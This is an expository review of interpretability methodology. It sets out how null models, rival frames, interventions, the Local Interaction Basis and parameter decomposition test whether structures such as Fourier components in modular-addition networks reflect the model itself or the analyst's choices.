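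Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It has since shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey says the team changed because models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, and because recent cases of unwanted behaviour have needed investigation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

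Cammarata has instead grown more optimistic about explaining networks' mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable even in very large models, so researchers can study them directly. If so, finding the parts would be much easier. But understanding each neuron separately may not reveal the frame in which they work together, as with the period-5 neurons Llama uses for addition.

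## Tests that separate the model's frame from the analyst's

Anyone can write a network's activations as a sum of waves, so settling the earlier cases took further tests. The wave description passed those tests in modular addition. The month circle in Llama failed as an account of how the model adds, and the spikes in number embeddings can appear without any model. Most of the evidence came from seven tests, and a wrong description can pass any single one of them.

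### Networks that lack the structure

A pattern is poor evidence for a claimed structure if it also appears in a null model, which lacks that structure. Different null models rule out different explanations. An untrained network shows what the architecture and the probe produce without training. A network trained on shuffled labels shows what training produces when there is no rule to learn. A table of word or number counts shows what the data produce without any network.

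*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) applied two such controls to a measure of complexity that falls when a network groks modular arithmetic. The measure stayed high in networks trained on random labels, so training alone does not lower it. Shuffling the weights of a network that had just grokked raised the measure back to its maximum, so the fall depended on how the weights were arranged and not only on their sizes. The same controls would also be suitable for testing a claim about Fourier sparsity.

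Sparse autoencoders impose a geometry on the activations, as a Fourier transform does, and they do badly on a test of this kind. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about the current token, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for weekdays even though the network has learned nothing about them.

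The features found in trained networks may still be right, but their interpretability is not evidence that training produced them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a measure that does distinguish trained transformers from ones with re-initialised weights. Its method trains the dictionaries so that each feature after an MLP depends on few of the features before it. The measure is the sparsity of the *Jacobian* between these features, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The Jacobians were always substantially sparser in the trained transformers. Ordinary sparse autoencoders showed a difference in the same direction, but the new method improved on them much more in trained networks than in re-initialised ones. Training was therefore easier to detect in the connections between features than in individual features.

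Passing such a test rules out only the explanation that the null model represents. In Othello, for instance, the comparison with an untrained network did not show that the colour labels were the wrong ones to use.

### Rival frames and their predictions

A frame can outperform its rivals just by having more adjustable parameters, so a fair comparison uses the same number of directions, the same kind of probe and the same unseen inputs for each frame. Choosing elements after looking at the data also gives a frame an advantage, so an analyst who picks the best five of fifty frequencies should also pick the best five elements of a rival frame.

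Even a fair comparison may not decide between frames that overlap. Cosets and irreps explained much the same weights in the permutation networks, and rules about last digits can also be written as sums of waves. The analyst then needs a prediction that follows from only one frame. For example, the sums 3 and 15 are the same month on a 12-month circle but different numbers on a line, so swapping them into an addition problem in Llama could distinguish the two accounts.

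Activations often line up with the neuron axes, perhaps because functions such as the ReLU act on each neuron separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested this explanation by training autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them, with activation functions that acted along other directions. In one network with 24 neurons, the function acted along 48 directions that were not the neuron axes.

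Bird rotated a narrow cone through the plane spanned by each pair of these directions and measured the share of activations inside it. After training, the share peaked when the cone pointed along the new directions. It had no such peak before training, and the activations did not align with the neuron axes. Bird had left out the activation function just before the measured layer, so that function could not have directly aligned the activations.

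Moving the function made a difference, so the neuron axes did not seem special only because analysts list activations that way. But Bird used small image networks and excluded other possible influences, such as normalisation and regularisation. In a large model, several influences could favour different axes.

### Keeping the frame and removing it

Interventions are most informative when researchers remove the frame's components in one test and everything else in another. They can also remove an equal number of random directions to check whether any damage of that size would have the same effect.

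*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, from October 2026, includes a two-sided check of this kind. Its transformers learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages that shared no tokens. For each language and task, the researchers recorded the MLP's activations on all 12,769 input pairs. They selected the five frequencies with the most power in waves that vary with the sum (or, for subtraction, the difference). The table gives averages over 20 models.

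| Task tested | Other task learned | Accuracy with only the five frequencies | Fall in accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 100% | 99.2 points |
| Subtraction | None | 100% | 99.6 points |
| Addition | Subtraction | 99.2% | 99.3 points |
| Addition | Larger of two numbers | 94.1% | 98.7 points |

The researchers did not apply the check to the task of picking the larger number, because that task depends on the numbers' ordinary order and there is no reason to expect waves in their sum or difference.

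A related experiment removed the eight directions along which the average activations for the 113 answers varied most, and compared this with removing random directions. In the final activations of the addition-only models, removing the top eight lowered accuracy by 99.2 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.1. The control matters more in the models that also learned to pick the larger number, because removing random directions there lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. A similar drop from removing the top eight would therefore have been weak evidence about the frame.

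Removing the answer directions found in a separately trained addition model also lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. So two networks can share a Fourier description and still store their waves in unrelated directions. Researchers who repeat an experiment from different random starts should expect the same family of functions, but not the same directions or even the same frequencies.

The symmetry of addition explains why the frequencies need not recur. There are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers modulo 113 that keep every sum correct. Each one multiplies the inputs by some k and adds a constant d, then multiplies the answers by k and adds 2d. Multiplying by k turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency k, so the task does not favor frequency 14 over frequency 35. The choice between them has to come from the random starting weights.

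Repetition also has a limit, because researchers usually analyse only the networks that succeed. This study required at least 98% accuracy on unseen pairs. Getting 20 such models took 51 runs for subtraction and 72 runs for addition combined with picking the larger number.

*From Groups to Rings* used interchange interventions on networks that had learned 11 *algebras*, which are systems with addition and multiplication. Some algebras split into parts that do not affect each other, as when pairs of numbers are multiplied entry by entry. Swapping the activations for one part between two inputs should then change only that part of the answer. In every network that had grokked, the swaps had the predicted effect at least 97% of the time. This supports the division into parts, though networks could still compute within each part in different ways.

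### Accounting for the remainder

A frame that explains 95% of the variance may miss something important in the other 5%. The weaker second frequency in the Pizza networks was enough to make their output look like the Clock's. An analyst should therefore check whether the remaining variance comes from noise, a second copy of the same information or a different mechanism.

In the modular addition transformer, discarding the remainder improved the loss, which suggests that it was mostly noise. But the remainder may contain components that cancel each other, which are harmless to remove together but damaging to remove separately. A thorough test therefore requires removing parts of the remainder in many combinations.

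### How the cases compare

The table rates eight claims on the seven tests. "Partly" means the evidence supports the claim only for some networks, or that researchers ran a weaker version of the test. *Blind recovery* means that a method found the frame without researchers specifying it in advance.

| Claim | Null model | Rival frames | Distinct prediction | Interventions | Remainder | Repetition | Blind recovery |
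|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers add modulo 113 with Fourier components | Passed | Partly | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Partly |
| Transformers with ordinary attention use the Clock | Failed | Partly | Passed | Partly | Not tried | Partly | Failed |
| Permutation networks use ρ-sets | Not tried | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Partly | Partly | Not tried |
| A spike at period 10 means a network encodes the last digit | Failed | Not tried | Failed | Not tried | Failed | Failed | Not tried |
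| Llama adds months by rotating a circle | Failed | Failed | Failed | Partly | Not tried | Not tried | Passed |
| Llama adds months as ordinary numbers, using waves | Not tried | Passed | Passed | Partly | Partly | Not tried | Passed |
| Othello-GPT tracks who owns each disc | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Partly | Passed | Not tried |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length on a curve | Partly | Partly | Passed | Passed | Partly | Partly | Passed |

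Four-digit multiplication is missing because Bai and colleagues measured how well Fourier functions fit the digits but did not remove or swap them.

Some entries are debatable. The Clock fails the null test because its formula also fits the output of networks whose attention cannot multiply, although reducing the embedding to one circle distinguished the two kinds of network. The ρ-sets gave much better accuracy guarantees than cosets, but the coset account left more details unspecified, so the comparison was uneven. Repetition is often impractical for large language models because each model usually has only one trained copy.

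The month circle passes the blind recovery test because Engels and colleagues found it with sparse autoencoders. The circle is real, but Llama does not use it for addition. Blind recovery reduces the influence of the analyst's expectations, but it does not show whether the structure comes from the data.

### Features of the data and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers argue that this is a general problem with studying activations one layer at a time, because activations reveal features of the data more readily than features of the model. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes each number separately and doesn't use the curve. Its activations will still trace the curve, and an analyst who looks only at the activations may mistake the curve for something the network has learned.

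As a second example, suppose a network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four dictionary entries will assign one to each combination, because then only one entry is active at a time. Separate entries for colour and shape would match what the later layers read, but the dictionary would be less sparse because two entries would be active at a time.

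The third example is closest to modular addition. Suppose ten ReLU neurons approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. That sum is the only direction that matters, but the activations alone don't identify it. PCA would probably return other directions, which exist only because the network needed ten neurons to build the function. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their ten directions from the transformer's output weights.

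Other researchers have raised several objections:

- Steering or removing a feature can reveal whether a model uses it, so an analyst can start from activations and then check.
- A description can be useful at a different level from the model's own. It is worth knowing that a model represents red squares, even if it handles colour and shape separately.
- Weights alone do not say what a network's inputs mean. The same weights might be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

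The proponents reply that an analyst who needs the later layers to find the right features is no longer studying activations in isolation. They also point out that the neuron axes describe every activation perfectly, yet few people would call that description an explanation. They accept that their examples do not prove that studying activations in isolation must fail.

The earlier cases support a moderate version of the argument. The month circle and the number spikes were features of the data that an analyst could easily have mistaken for parts of a calculation. But researchers also found the right description of the Othello board by probing activations, once they had the right labels and confirmed them with interventions.

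### The Local Interaction Basis

If activations alone do not identify a model's features, a blind method could also use their effect on the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, built such a method and tried it on modular addition. It works backwards from the output. The last layer gets only PCA, and each earlier layer goes through these steps:

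1. Apply PCA to the layer's activations, drop the directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. For every input x, compute the Jacobian J(x), which gives the response of each feature in the next layer to a small change along each direction in this one.
3. Find the direction v of length 1 that makes Σ |J(x)v|² largest, with the sum running over the inputs. Then find the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on.
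4. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The rescaling in step 1 is important because it gives all directions equal variance. Rotating the axes then leaves the variances equal, so they give no reason to prefer any particular axes. The choice depends instead on the effect on the next layer.

Suppose a layer's activations vary a lot along direction A, a little along B and not at all along C, and the next layer responds only to B. PCA would rank A first. The Local Interaction Basis drops C in step 1 and A in step 4, which leaves B.

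Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers on addition modulo 113 from different random starts, using the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues. They found directions in each network without reference to waves, and used the Fourier transform only afterwards to label them. They then counted how many of the ten most important directions in each of three layers had over 90% of their variance at a single frequency, for a maximum of 30 per network.

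| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

About half of the directions were nearly pure waves, far more than expected from random mixtures of several frequencies. Smooth data can explain the month circle but not these waves, because nothing in the training data marks 4 and 5 as neighbours. Blind recovery therefore worked fairly well, but the more elaborate method beat PCA only in the fifth network. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that it had no consistent advantage on this measure.

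Part of the reason may be that some frequencies are equally strong. Both methods can separate two directions only if their variances or effects differ. When two frequencies tie, any mixture of them does equally well, so a method can find the right subspace but return the wrong axes. The measure is also too strict for later layers, where a useful direction may contain several frequencies.

In the layer after attention, the Local Interaction Basis included three irrelevant directions across the five networks, compared with about 14 for PCA. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, it also needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. Grouping the directions automatically by frequency worked well in one network after some tuning, but not reliably in the others.

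The researchers also tested the method on an image classifier, where no formula was available. The network sorted small pictures into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. At each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA had spread the distinction over several directions. In the last layer, this direction distinguished them nearly as well as the whole network did. When the researchers corrected each picture's value along this direction to the average for its true kind, accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network uses the direction, which the method found without anyone proposing it in advance.

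The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, the four leading directions tracked a token's position in the text, and two of them were sine waves. PCA found nearly the same directions. Position is a smooth variable, so sine waves are unsurprising. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. Removing 80% to 95% of the connections raised the loss only modestly, but this was also true with PCA.

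Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that they were wrong to assume a basis for language models, which may store more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, no basis in the strict sense, Fourier or otherwise, could match such a model completely.

### Taking the weights apart

Several of the same researchers later developed *parameter decomposition*, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. Each part should be simple, and together the parts must add up to the original weights. As few parts as possible should matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others must not change the output.

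Apollo Research reported that the first version of the method largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but only with a lot of tuning, and still mixed some of them together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory required. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing its weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. About 10,000 of these pieces were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered for each token.

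Two results help test whether the pieces come from the model or from the analyst. As a sparse dictionary grows, its features tend to split into narrower ones, so the number of features partly depends on the size the analyst chose. But when Braun and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the original number of pieces, the number it used barely changed. The pieces also span the architecture's own units, with one pair directing attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once.

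The decomposition is still approximate. When the researchers removed the supposedly unimportant pieces, the remaining model performed only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the removal method.

Their work also shows that keeping only a few components can mislead. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six components kept, the probability rose to 0.895. The researchers then let an optimiser restore some of the discarded components, fully or partly, in the most damaging combination it could find, and the probability fell below 0.0005. With 150 components kept, the probability under the same test was 0.443. The six components can produce the answer by themselves, but they do not counteract other parts of the network that make different words more likely.

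The same attack would be a harder test of the key frequencies in modular addition than removing the other frequencies one at a time or all together, as researchers have done. It is unclear how strong the attack should be. The full decomposition withstood about 20 steps of optimisation reasonably well but broke down by 160, and Braun and colleagues don't think complete resistance would be desirable.

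Nobody appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a modular addition network, and it could be difficult to do. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers accepted that the method would struggle to separate circuits in one layer that are all used at every position of every input. The key frequencies in modular addition may pose this problem, since each contributes to every answer.

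A known answer would still help in judging the method. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) notes that decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no ground truth to guide the work. The paper's own method targets only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

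Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping part of a network's activations can change its answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. Suppose that three activations d, e and f produce the output f + 2e. Both d and f are −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, while e is always 0. The output therefore varies only with f, because d does not affect it and e is dormant.

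We can now replace the part of a first-kind input's activations that lies along the direction halfway between d and e with the same part from a second-kind input. The two inputs differ by 2 along d, and projecting that difference onto the diagonal adds 1 to d and 1 to e. The output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, as if we had swapped the variable that the network uses. But f has not changed, and swapping d or e alone would have had no effect.

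*Distributed alignment search*, which Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, could find such a direction because it searches for whatever makes the swaps work. An analyst can check by splitting the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and swapping each separately. Ablations in ordinary runs also help because they don't import activations from another input. In Llama, switching off 28 neurons sharply lowered accuracy on both months and sums, which makes a purely dormant pathway less plausible.

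In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to how that team had trained and evaluated its directions. Both sides accept that the example is possible, but they disagree about how often a successful swap is misleading and how to recognise one that is.

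Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network if the analyst may use any map between activations and hypothetical variables.

Suppose a network does modular addition correctly by some unknown method, and each pair of numbers produces different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can turn the activations for 3 + 4 into the angles for 3 and 4, and do the same for every other pair. If we replace the angle for 3 with the angle for 8 and run the map in reverse, we get the network's activations for 8 + 4, and the network answers 12. This intervention succeeds every time, even if the network uses a lookup table, because the map supplies the right activations.

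One condition of the proof is that different inputs keep different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on two tasks, deciding whether pairs of items match and working out who receives something in a sentence. Interchange interventions succeeded almost perfectly even in networks with random weights. They acknowledge that the proof resembles overfitting, but their learned maps also worked on unseen inputs, so testing on held-out data is not enough to prevent the problem.

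The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. A linear map, such as the one in distributed alignment search, is much less able to do the calculation itself. But it can miss a variable that the network stores in a curved or combined form, as a linear probe for colour missed the discs in Othello. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they think researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Running the same search on an untrained network would help with that judgement by showing how much of the success could come from the map alone.
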